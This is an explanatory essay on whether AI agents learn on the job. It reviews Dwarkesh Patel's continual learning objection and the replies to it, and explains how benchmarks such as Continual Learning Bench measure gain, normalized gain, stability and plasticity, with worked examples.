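# Tests of whether AI agents learn on the job

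## The objection and what would count as learning on the job

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads a task, takes an action such as opening a file or querying a database, reads the result, and continues until it finishes. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and controls what text the model sees at each step. Agents now write software, fill in spreadsheets and operate web browsers, and they bring more general knowledge to the work than any employee does. The continual learning objection is that, despite this knowledge, agents don't get better at a particular job by doing it, or improve far less than a person does, and therefore won't replace workers soon. The name comes from the research term "continual learning", which means improving through experience after a system has gone into use, while keeping the abilities it had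 before.

### Patel's version

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave the objection its best-known form in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting and help write essays. These are short, self-contained text tasks, which should suit a language model better than almost any other work, yet Patel rated the results five out of ten. A new hire might also start at five, but it bothered Patel that the models stayed there. A user can reword the standing instructions, but Patel found that this produced nothing like the improvement he had seen in his human editors, who noticed small things on their own about what his audience liked and changed how they worked.

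Patel accepted that models can learn within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for about the first four paragraphs would be bad. He would tell the model so and replace them with his own text, and its suggestions then improved. All of that learning disappeared when the session ended. Summaries preserve only part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation that had taken the two of them some effort, because the summary left out the reason for it.

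Patel illustrates why notes fall short with a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing, hearing the result and adjusting. In his example, each pupil instead gets one attempt, which ends at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries. Patel argues that no pupil would ever play well from the notes, however many rounds this went on. The analogy assumes that the skill cannot be taught in words and that every pupil starts as a beginner. The first assumption is true of some office work, such as an editor's sense of which clip is funny, but false of a lot of it, such as knowing which form goes to which department. The second is doubtful for a language model, which has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about nearly every trade.

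Patel concluded from this that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, AI would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because models could do many subtasks passably but could not build up the context that makes someone useful to a firm. He would count an AI video editor as having learned on the job if, after six months, it understood the channel as well as a human editor would.

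In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on the AI laboratories' purchases of practice environments from a whole supply chain of companies. In such an environment, a model rehearses a task like navigating a browser or building a financial model in Excel, and a program checks the outcome. Patel reasoned that if models will soon pick up such skills at work, this rehearsal is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do what people do is not close. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or merely looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and one could easily train for it. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way a particular lab prepares its slides,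 and then another for the lab's next small task.

This is a good argument about the present but a weaker one about the future. A laboratory might train spreadsheet skills into a model because customers will pay for them this year, whatever it expects in three years. Patel considers a related reply, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools like browsers and terminals, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. In a comment on the essay, a reader raises a possibility more awkward for the argument, that practice in enough varied environments might itself produce a general ability to take notes and work things out in unfamiliar ones. In that case, this training would be how models become able to learn on the job, and its existence would not be evidence that such learning is far off.

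### Three places to keep a lesson

Much of the later argument depends on where an agent's experience is stored. Suppose an agent prepares a weekly sales report for the manager of a chain of shops. In the first week the manager tells it to leave returned goods out of the total, because the returns desk enters them a month late.

The lesson starts out in the context, the text the model can read while it works. Context has a maximum length and lasts only as long as something stores it. The agent leaves returns out for the rest of that session, although the model itself has not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The lesson is gone when the session closes, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

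The agent can also write the lesson down. Stored notes take many forms (memory files, lists of rules, "skill" files with instructions for a recurring job, searchable records of past sessions), but they all work by putting text back into the context later. Next Monday the agent opens its file, reads "exclude returns from sales total", and gets the report right. But if the manager then asks which products customers send back most, an agent whose note omits the reason for the rule may exclude returns again and ruin the report. Patel's lost optimisation is an example of the same problem. Models also differ in how sensibly they use their notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up a stray note at the top of its context when it is irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignores the same note.

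Finally, a developer can put the lesson into the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to anything. The agent would then leave returns out of a sales total without having to read a reminder, much as an experienced clerk does. But developers normally freeze the weights before release, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why they are reluctant to change them afterward. Training on new material tends to overwrite old abilities, an effect researchers named catastrophic forgetting because it is so abrupt. A single remark from a manager is also very little to train on. And if thousands of firms share the model, a careless update could remove returns from all of their reports. A common compromise, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a thin extra layer on top. The article compares this to a sticky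 note in a cookbook, which can adjust a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

### A definition that leaves the mechanism open

According to Transformer, learning fundamentally means updating a model's weights, so a model that looks things up in a database cannot learn from its mistakes. By that definition, the sales agent with its notes file learned nothing, no matter how good its reports became.

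AI safety researchers have proposed a broader definition. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. It is an effective one to the extent that it gains new capabilities efficiently from those updates and does not badly damage the capabilities it already had. The first condition is close to yes-or-no, and the other two are matters of degree. The updates may be to the weights, context, notes, tools or harness. "Persistent" means lasting as long as the lesson is useful, so a single session that ran for months would qualify even if someone erased it afterwards. The third condition allows for some rustiness, which people have too, but not for an agent losing the ability to do the payroll because it learned to write the sales report.

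There are good reasons to test the objection by judging an agent's behaviour rather than its mechanism. The objection is about whether an employer could use an agent in place of a worker, and the manager in the example cares whether the tenth report is better than the first, not where the improvement is stored. Requiring a change of weights would fail every agent with fixed weights before anyone had watched it work. It could also pass a system that constantly updates its weights but has learned nothing about the firm that uses it. Patel's own example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is Cursor Tab, a feature of a code editor that predicts the programmer's next edit. Its weights change as it learns from over 400 million requests a day, but all of those requests train a single objective (which suggested edits people accept), and it does not learn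 different things for different users.

How an agent learns still matters for predicting whether it will keep improving. Someone who thinks notes cannot convey certain skills will expect an agent that relies on notes to stop improving at some point, and a behavioural test can check whether it does.

### Are notes and context enough?

In February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball thought that AI agents were closer to learning on the job than he had realised. He had been using two coding agents, one running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the other OpenAI's Codex 5.3, neither of which was a new kind of model. When he asked for something complex, Opus in particular would look through his earlier projects for similar problems. For example, it might find from an unrelated project two months before that a certain dataset needs a non-obvious preparation step before a certain tool can use it, and plan for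 that step in the new work. Engineers pick up such things over weeks and months on the job, and Ball saw no reason to treat what the agent did as different.

This is one user's experience, with no comparison to an agent that could not see the old projects. It also comes from software engineering, where nearly everything that matters is already in a file. Patel had expected notes to work best there, and his June 2025 essay called text summaries brittle "outside of software engineering". The agent also carried over a fact, which is different from a skill like a saxophonist's technique. But much of what separates a second-year employee from a new one is facts of this kind, so Ball's report counts against the stronger form of the objection, that users cannot teach a model anything lasting.

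Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is on, and calls it an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that draws researchers in because it is fascinating. He argues that language models will not learn the way people do, but that they already pick up on subtle context quickly. If developers give reasoning models far more context and retrieve the relevant parts well, he thinks the result will be indistinguishable from learning. He is mostly extrapolating from how much memory features had improved in his own use.

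In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) answers Patel's June 2025 essay point by point. He argues that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to show a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, Patel could have it leave a comment in the code explaining the optimisation, as human programmers do. Mowshowitz adds that the saxophone teacher works under odd restrictions. A user of language models can send in the same pupil in the same state of mind as often as he likes, with millions of words of notes, and can have that pupil build tools. Mowshowitz also thinks the comparison with employees is lopsided, because in many jobs a new hire costs the firm more than he earns it for years, and hardly anyone has put comparable effort into training an agent for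 one position. That seems right, but it concedes part of the point. Patel's editors improved without anyone curating examples for them, and an agent that needs a diligent user to notice what it should learn is a less complete substitute for a worker.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave what is probably the most useful reply, in a comment beneath Patel's essay. He agreed with much of it, including that learning on the job is very useful and that mass automation of office work would need further progress. But he rejected the idea that people learn in a way that is different in kind from the methods already used on models. His guess is that a person at work mostly notices when something has gone well or badly, either because a colleague says so or by looking at the result, and then adjusts. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to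 a good outcome, works in a similar way. Models are worse than people at judging whether their own work is good, and at keeping those judgements reliable once they start optimising for a favourable verdict. They also have lower sample efficiency, meaning they learn less from each experience. Both are differences of degree, and Greenblatt thinks both are shrinking, though when a reader asked for evidence on sample efficiency he conceded that there wasn't great public data.

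He also doubted that an inability to learn was usually what held agents back. In mid-2025 they could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task, and he thought the typical cause was general confusion and poor agency, and that ignorance of the particular workplace had little to do with it. (He allowed that Patel's podcast tasks might be an exception, and thought some simple fine-tuning would probably fix those.) This part of his reply is now dated, because models handle much longer and harder tasks. If other limits were hiding the learning problem, it should be getting easier to see. Patel's remark about OpenAI's GPT-6 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) is consistent with that: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." But this is one employer's remark, and Patel reports no trial in which the model had six months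 of his feedback to work with.

### The case for changing the weights

Patel made his fullest argument against relying on context in June 2026, and he began by putting the other side's case well. People say a new employee is not worth the salary for the first six months, but the other side can answer that those six months might fit in the context window.

His first answer is about memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token of context (a word or piece of a word) takes up 320 kilobytes of working storage, so a million tokens of one user's history would occupy about 320 gigabytes. Training left about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model read, roughly 35 million times less. Patel grants that newer designs compress the working storage, so these figures show why nobody keeps everything in context today but don't rule it out for the future. His second answer is that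 compression is part of learning. People with near-perfect recall of arbitrary detail can struggle with abstraction, and someone who is good at a job has extracted a few right intuitions from many days of work, most of which he has forgotten. Patel concludes that lessons have to end up in the weights.

Patel acknowledges that weight updates have the opposite weakness, because they need huge amounts of data and one workplace supplies very little. The remedy he finds most promising is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the same model serves as both a teacher, which has the whole session in its context, and a student, which doesn't. The student attempts a real task, and training shifts its predictions at each step towards those the teacher would have made. This doesn't require a score for the job, and the student learns what the teacher would do differently without memorising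 a transcript. The method works only if the teacher learned the right things in context. So by mid-2026 Patel and his critics agreed more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both sides thought the quick learning happens in context, but they disagreed about whether it can stay there.

Others reach the same conclusion about weights for different reasons. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent must always keep updating its approximations from its own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to train a team's knowledge into the weights so that a model knows a company the way an employee of several years does.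 All four have founded companies to build such systems, so they stand to gain if notes are not enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is less hopeful about the technique. He told Transformer that current methods still need people to package the training data, whereas a system that learned as people do would gather data from its own experience and work out what problem it was facing.

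### Did Patel change his mind in 2026?

Patel later changed his mind substantially about timing, but not about what agents currently lack. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he told the saxophone story again and repeated that an AI which can only leave itself text files between sessions will not perform whole jobs as competently as people. By November he expected superintelligence within a few years, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). In the December essay, he had found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner. He now thinks they may well do it, because AI research, like mathematics, offers plenty of results that a machine can check. Eleven days later he was still saying that the missing learning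 abilities make models less productive. His expectation that automated research will remove this limitation sooner is not evidence that agents have begun to learn on the job.

### Where the two sides expect different results

Some of the quarrel is over words, but a fair amount of it comes down to things one could observe.

- Give an agent a long run of tasks in one workplace and let it keep notes. Patel's view implies a learning curve (performance plotted against experience) that rises while the agent collects facts and then flattens well below an experienced person. Lambert and Mowshowitz should expect it to keep climbing, or at least to flatten higher with each improvement in context and retrieval.
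- If the saxophone example is a fair one, notes should help a great deal with lessons that fit in a sentence, like the rule about returns, and very little with judgement, like choosing clips for an audience. They should also help more in programming than in work that leaves less text behind.
- On Greenblatt's account agents should do best where a person or a program marks the work and worst where they must mark it themselves, with both gaps narrowing from one model to the next. He would also expect many failures to be blunders that any competent outsider could spot. Patel would expect more of the kind that only somebody who knew the firm would notice.
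- Put an agent that keeps notes beside one that has the same notes and also updates its weights. Patel, Sutton and Biderman need the second to pull ahead over weeks of work. If it doesn't, Lambert is right that the distinction makes no practical difference.
- Laboratories should lose interest in buying practice environments for one office skill after another once their models can pick those skills up at work. This follows from Patel's December argument, and it would be visible from outside, though commercial reasons for the spending could keep it going for a while.

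## How a test separates learning from ability

Several of these predictions concern improvement over a run of tasks, but a rising score doesn't by itself show that an agent has improved. If an agent answers forty questions about a company's database and gets more of the last ten right than of the first ten, it may have learned to use the database, or the last ten questions may have been easier. Conversely, an agent could learn a great deal during *ContinualSkillBench* while its raw score fell, because the test's 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains get progressively harder.

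A high score alone is weak evidence that an agent learned on the job, because the model may have been good at the work before it started or may have seen the answers in training. *CLDyB* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes growing concern that the enormous datasets used to train current models contaminate tests of continual learning in this way. For example, an agent that quickly fixes a bug in a well-known open-source library may be recalling the published fix.

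### Running the same tasks twice

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with these problems by comparing each system with itself. Their benchmark, which came out in June 2026, has six sequences of between 12 and 120 tasks, from querying an unfamiliar database to playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. A system goes through each sequence in a stateful run, keeping whatever it has accumulated, whether that is conversation, notes, files or changed weights. It also does the same tasks in a stateless run, in which the testers wipe everything between one task and the next. The gain on a task is the difference:

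gain = stateful score − stateless score

The difficulty of the eighth question and the model's prior knowledge are the same in both runs, so they cancel out in the comparison. The remaining difference is the effect of the first seven questions on the model's answer to the eighth.

The subtraction removes memorised answers but not all of their effects. One of the six sequences consists of 19 real bugs from two public Python libraries, tablib and tenacity. A model that read these libraries in training already has some idea where the main source file is and how the maintainers write tests, so it has less to learn from the early bugs. This contamination pushes the gain towards zero, so a small gain on public code is poor evidence that an agent can't learn. The database sequence is better protected. It uses public Amazon review data, but the researchers changed it in ways no model could know in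 advance, giving the columns cryptic names and storing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else.

Gain is also the difference between two noisy measurements. Asawa and colleagues average five stateful runs but do the stateless run only once, because the order of the tasks can't affect it. But a model can still answer the same question differently on a second run. In their results for each sequence, the error margin on the gain equals the margin on the stateful score, so it leaves out uncertainty in the stateless score. Subtracting the reported gains from the reported scores on the 19 bugs gives GPT-5.4 a stateless total between 8.1 and 10.0, depending on the memory software around it, even though that memory started every task empty. Some of the spread probably comes from differences in the software's instructions and some from chance. Ten of the twelve gains in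 that sequence are smaller than the spread.

### Normalized gain, and how it misleads

The six sequences use different units, such as queries saved, poker winnings and forecast accuracy. To combine them, the benchmark divides the gain by the room for improvement that the system had:

normalized gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

Physics teachers have long used the same formula to compare classes that start a course with different levels of knowledge. The example below applies it to three invented systems, on a scale with a maximum of 1.0. The third, System C, does fifty pass-or-fail tasks and appears in two versions that differ by a few answers.

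| System | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 25% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 10% |
| C, one more task right | 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.02 | 100% |
| C, one more task wrong | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | −100% |

System A gained 0.15 of the 0.60 it had left to gain, or a quarter. System B gained a tenth of the 0.20 it had left. A therefore ranks well above B as a learner, but B did better work throughout. Even with its memory wiped, B outperforms A with all of its experience, so an employer choosing between them today would take B.

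Normalized gain is very sensitive to single tasks when the stateless score is near the maximum, as the rows for System C show. System C got 49 of the 50 tasks right in the stateless run, so one extra success gives a gain of 100% and one extra failure gives −100%. A single lucky answer would have moved System A's gain by only about three percentage points. The formula divides by zero when the stateless score is exactly 1.0. It also treats losses unevenly, since a 0.20 fall in score is a normalized gain of −33% for System A and −100% for System B.

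Even an ideal learner would have a normalized gain below 100% on these two sequences, because the maximum score is out of reach. On the database sequence, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question, and it earns the full score only by answering correctly without running any. Nobody could do that on the first question about a database they had never seen. The maximum for the 19 bugs likewise requires the agent to solve every one in a single step. So a normalized gain of 25% doesn't mean that an agent learned a quarter of what an ideal learner would have. The paper doesn't estimate the ideal learner's score for either sequence or give a human score for comparison.

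Gain can be badly misleading when read alone. In the Cohort Studies sequence, agents estimate survival rates for a fictional disease, and a negative score means that an agent did worse than if it had reported the overall average for every group of patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of any system there, +0.795, but also the lowest score, −0.784, so its stateless score must have been about −1.58. The same model without a notepad had a stateless score of about +0.58. The notepad system did very badly without experience, perhaps because of one unlucky baseline run, and experience made up only part of the deficit.

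Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, considers gain, reward (the benchmark's name for the score) and cost together instead of combining them into one number. Reward measures the quality of the work. To average it across sequences, the benchmark normalizes it against a fixed baseline, the stateless score of GPT-5.4, so that new entries never change earlier scores. A system with a negative normalized reward did worse with experience than GPT-5.4 did without any. Carrying experience forward also costs money, and a full run of the six sequences cost from $7.60 to $62.80, depending on the system. An agent that needs fewer steps each time may still cost more if the model has to read a growing history at every step.

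### What a sequence of tasks needs

Giving an agent the questions from an existing benchmark one after another does not work as a test of learning. Asawa illustrates this with AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark. Solving the first problem does little to help anyone with the second. The designers of ordinary benchmarks deliberately choose varied, independent questions so that they can average the results. If an agent doesn't improve over a series of AIME problems, the reason may only be that nothing from the earlier problems applied to the later ones.

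Asawa and colleagues therefore set three conditions: headroom, shared structure and usable feedback.

Headroom means that every system starts well below the maximum and can close the gap only by learning things specific to this environment. In another talk, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa says that a GPT-6 that learned in the same way as GPT-5 shouldn't be expected to score higher on the benchmark. The benchmark's sequences only partly meet this standard. When the models' memory was wiped after every hand of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands, while GPT-5.4 won about 134. Sonnet was therefore better at beating these opponents before either model had learned anything about them. Unlike reward, gain corrects for this head start.

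Shared structure is a regularity across the tasks that the agent isn't told about but can discover. In the database, it is the pattern of cryptic names and odd price formats. In the poker sequence, one opponent calls every bet and never folds, so an agent that notices can bet heavily on good hands and stop bluffing.

Feedback is usable if it lets the agent tell whether what it did worked, as an error message, a failed test or a score does. Cohort Studies barely meets this condition. Agents see five studies, each with its own biased sample and its own names for the variables, and get no score between tasks. They can improve only by noticing how the studies fit together or conflict. Two or three experts reviewed each of the benchmark's sequences and judged that there was something to learn, yet no system learned much from Cohort Studies. The agents may be poor at this kind of learning, or the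 hints may be too faint for people as well. A person actually learning from the sequence would be stronger evidence that it is learnable than an expert's opinion.

### What chained benchmarks do measure

Chaining ordinary tasks can still answer a slightly different question, whether keeping a session open helps or hurts in ordinary work. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) object that a sequence built to reward learning can't answer it. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks that weren't designed to build on one another and grouped them by setting, with up to 20 tasks for the same simulated smartphone user or up to 40 bug reports from the same code repository. They then ran the tasks with and without resets.

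When the models kept their history, the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, so success rates alone show no learning. But all three models produced between 20% and 60% less output, and on the code tasks they inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files and began editing sooner. Reduced effort is good evidence of learning only if the quality of the work holds up. For Opus and GPT-5.4, the reduction looks like that of a programmer who has got to know a codebase and stopped looking everything up. DeepSeek cut its effort even more on the code tasks and did worse, which looks more like carelessness.

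The measured gain therefore depends on what the testers score. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found that it also depends on when they score it. They gave five agents a series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each, and tracked the best solution so far on a 100-point scale. A quarter of the way through the time, agents that remembered earlier problems led copies without memory by 24.0 points on average. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points. Memory helped the agents reach good solutions much sooner but barely improved their final ones.

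Qin and colleagues also tested what the agent carried over, which gain doesn't measure. A stateful agent has its old conversation, its old code and any general lessons it drew, and any of these could produce the improvement. So they gave agents lessons that an agent had written about the relevant earlier problems, a shuffled set of lessons, or no lessons. If shuffled lessons helped as much as relevant ones, the lessons' content wouldn't explain the improvement. The relevant lessons changed agents' first attempts and how they searched for better ones, but didn't consistently improve the final result.

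### Stability and plasticity

Workplaces change, and an agent that has learned the old arrangements can be worse off than one that knows nothing. Asawa and colleagues build such changes into their sequences. After question 20 of the database sequence, they rename one table, add a new price column without removing the outdated one, and split the dates for one group of products into separate year and month columns. The agent then has to discard the knowledge that is out of date and keep the rest.

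To show how a system copes with new conditions, the normalized gain is divided into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability covers the first task of each phase, before the agent has had any feedback on the new conditions. Plasticity covers all the later tasks in the phase. Each part is the stateful mean minus the stateless mean for its group of tasks, multiplied by the group's share of all tasks and divided by the same room for improvement as in the normalized gain. The two parts add up to the normalized gain.

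Suppose System A from the table works through ten tasks, with a migration after the fifth, and its stateless score is 0.40 on every task. In the stateful run, it scores 0.40 on task 1, when it has no experience yet, and 0.60 on tasks 2 to 5. On task 6 it relies on its old notes and drops to 0.30, then recovers to 0.60 on the last four tasks. Its mean stateful score is 0.55, as in the table.

Tasks 1 and 6, which each open a phase, average 0.35, or 0.05 below the stateless score. They are a fifth of the tasks, so stability is 0.2 × (−0.05) / 0.60, or about −1.7%. The other eight average 0.60, or 0.20 above the stateless score, so plasticity is 0.8 × 0.20 / 0.60, or about 26.7%. They sum to 25%, but that total doesn't show that this agent was briefly worse than a beginner, which might be the most important thing to know about a payroll clerk.

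Because of the weighting, stability will usually be small. Only questions 1 and 21 open a phase in the database sequence, and on question 1 the agent has no past to draw on, so everything rests on one question in forty. It makes sense to look at its sign and to compare systems with each other, but not to conclude that a system is much more plastic than stable. (One illustration in the paper gives two systems a stability of 13.5% and 9% on a sequence of 90 tasks in three phases. That is more than the formula allows, so these figures presumably leave out the weighting.)

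The names also suggest causes that the arithmetic can't establish. The paper's example of a stability failure comes from an agent that forecasts furniture sales. After scoring 0.945, the agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York and flattened its forecast to about 228 a year. It then scored 0.936, decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580 in 2040. It never combined the two results into an intermediate forecast.

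The example of a plasticity failure comes from Cohort Studies. By the fifteenth task, the agent had seen data relevant to 28 patient groups that were missing from the current study. It decided that these groups belonged to another study's scheme and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them. Most people would call this failure to use old knowledge a stability problem. The formula counts it under plasticity because it happened on the third task of a phase, whereas the flattened bed-frame forecast happened on the first. The split between stability and plasticity therefore shows reliably when an agent loses ground, but is much less reliable for identifying the cause.

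### Forward and backward transfer

Researchers on continual learning also use an older pair of measures. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on a task the agent hasn't done yet. Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on one it has already done. Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after experience with the first i tasks. Then, for a sequence of n tasks:

forward transfer to task j = R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)

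backward transfer to task j = R(n, j) − R(j, j)

Researchers usually average each measure over the tasks in the sequence. R(0, j) is the score with no experience, so the gain on any task after the first is a form of forward transfer.

Measuring backward transfer requires retesting an agent on old work. If an agent scores 0.70 on a sales report, spends two months on payroll and then scores 0.60 on the same report, the backward transfer is −0.10, and it has forgotten something. If it scores 0.75, it learned something useful about sales from the payroll work. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping earlier abilities and carrying experience over to future tasks among the things a deployed agent should ideally do. A test that only moves on to new tasks can miss the loss of earlier abilities. Most of Continual Learning Bench moves on to new tasks, although its poker sequence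 brings back two earlier opponents.

An agent that keeps notes complicates this measure. Its weights are frozen, so it can't forget the way a retrained model does, but it may pull up the wrong note and do worse than it would with no notes. It may also score well on a repeated task because the answer is in its files, which shows little beyond good record-keeping. Testers can account for this by also setting related tasks that the agent has never seen.

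### Controlling how the tasks relate

Even a careful comparison of stateful and stateless runs can be uninformative if nobody knows which earlier tasks should have helped. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) address this by designing compositional streams, in which a later task can reuse code, evidence or a procedure from an earlier one. They compare these with naive streams, which don't guarantee anything reusable. In a compositional stream, an agent might first write a function that reads the dates in a log file, and later have to count errors per week, which requires reading the dates. In a naive stream, the second task might be a sorting puzzle.

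The tasks cover coding, web research and reasoning about language. Some come from HumanEval-Pro, a set of programming problems in which a harder question builds on the solution to a simpler one. Shu and colleagues have agents go through a stream of tasks twice, and also test them on tasks that weren't in the stream. This can distinguish an agent that kept its old answers from one that learned something more general.

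They used these streams to compare different designs for an agent's memory, all with fixed weights. The designs were hard to tell apart on naive streams, but the differences were much clearer on compositional streams, particularly in plasticity. A researcher who tested only on unsorted tasks could easily have concluded that memory design hardly matters, when the better designs had little chance to show an advantage on those tasks. This is a reason to distrust some negative results about agent memory, especially those from chained benchmarks.

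Gains on the naive streams and the held-out tasks were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. An agent at work meets some tasks where an old lesson applies and others where it doesn't, so it has to judge when to use the lesson. To study this, Shu and colleagues built MemProbe, a memory system that stores general insights, reusable skills and records of past tasks. It filters out experiences that seem unreliable before consolidating the rest.

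*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, has an even tighter design. Before each advanced task, which takes four basic actions, the agent practises on two related tasks that take two actions each. The paper treats the success rate on the advanced task as a direct measure of continual learning, but the rate shows learning only when compared with that of agents that had no practice, which the researchers also measured. This design also means that the researchers do part of the learner's job. They chose two tasks that would help and set them just before the agent needed them, whereas an employee has to work out which of several hundred past jobs is relevant to the current one.

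## Learning curves across tasks in one workplace

In Continual Learning Bench, the agent has to work that out for itself, as it does in a test that simulates a trainee's first days at a company and in another made up of linked professional assignments. All three give the agent different tasks in one setting. Only Continual Learning Bench also repeats the tasks with the agent's memory wiped, so its scores are the easiest to interpret.

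### Forty questions about one database

Asawa and colleagues filled the database with 50,000 products from each of Amazon's office, electronics and musical instrument departments, along with their reviews, and split the data across ten tables. The agent gets no description of the tables and has to answer 40 questions written by an expert.

The eighth question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. To answer it, an agent must know that electronics is group g2, that its reviews are in the table g2_reviews, and that the vrf column contains a 1 for each verified purchase. An agent that has already noted these facts needs one query. The researchers estimate that an agent without them needs two or three. Other features of the database can mislead an agent that generalises too quickly. Electronics has no table of product attributes and musical instruments has no table of categories,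 so a query that works for one department can fail for another. One column contains average ratings that are out of date and missing for 70% of office products.

A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 permitted queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that answers the eighth question correctly therefore scores 0.93 if it needs one query and 0.80 if it needs three. The gains on this sequence are too large to come only from saving a couple of queries per question. Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the best normalized gain of any system, 44%, averaging 0.55 per question in the stateful run and 0.21 in the stateless run. An agent that averages 0.21 must be getting most questions wrong or using nearly all of its queries. Experience therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting the agent reach a correct answer at all, which an employer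 would value more than a few saved queries.

An agent could easily miss the migration after question 20. A query on the old price column in electronics still runs, but it returns an outdated figure without an error message. The old attributes table for musical instruments is still there under a name ending in "_legacy", but some of its rows are missing. Using only what the migration added doesn't work either, because a new column for verified purchases of office products has values for only 70% of the reviews. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep mistaken early beliefs about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

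### Where the twelve systems improved

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues reported results for twelve systems, which combined five models with six ways of keeping experience. The simplest way is to leave the full history of the sequence in the context. Sonnet 4.6 with full history had the best normalized gain, 25.4%, and cost $30.40 for all six sequences. ACE, a memory system that updates a playbook of lessons after every task, gained 8.6% and cost $62.80. Because ACE ran on GPT-5.4, it is fairer to compare it with GPT-5.4 using full history, which gained 20.1% for $18.40.

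None of the more elaborate systems clearly beat the full history, and some did much worse. The researchers go further and conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform ACE and a notepad that the model edits itself, which gained only 7.8% with GPT-5.4. But Mem0, which extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, almost exactly as much as the full history, at about the same cost. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 23.9%, well within the margin of error of the best result.

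Learning was also uneven across the six sequences. The table breaks down the best system's average of 25.4%, using the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for each sequence.

| Sequence | Tasks | Stateless score per task | Stateful score per task | Maximum | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 12 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
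| Radio channels | 90 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Software bugs | 19 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Survival estimates | 20 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker hands | 120 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

Nearly half of the total comes from the furniture sales sequence, without which the average would be 16%. Each year, the agent sees one year of sales from one of three shops and has to forecast five years of demand in all three. Its files carry over between tasks, so it can accumulate past sales data and reuse its forecasting code. Its score rises by the third forecast and then stays high, the clearest learning curve in the benchmark. But a stateless agent has to forecast from a single year in a single shop, and anyone would forecast better with several years of data, so much of the gain, though useful, may come from keeping the old sales data.

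The radio sequence is a purer test of memory. An agent reads 90 scans of a radio band and after each one reports which channels belong to a transmitter, including transmitters that are currently silent. All twelve systems had the same stateless score, 0.22, presumably because an agent without memory can report only what is on the air. Differences in the stateful scores therefore reflect what each system remembered and how it used that information. GPT-5.4 with its full history averaged 0.51. With ACE, the same model stayed at 0.22, so the playbook preserved nothing useful about the channels. Even an agent with perfect memory would score below 1, because some of the 13 channels hardly appear until the last 30 scans.

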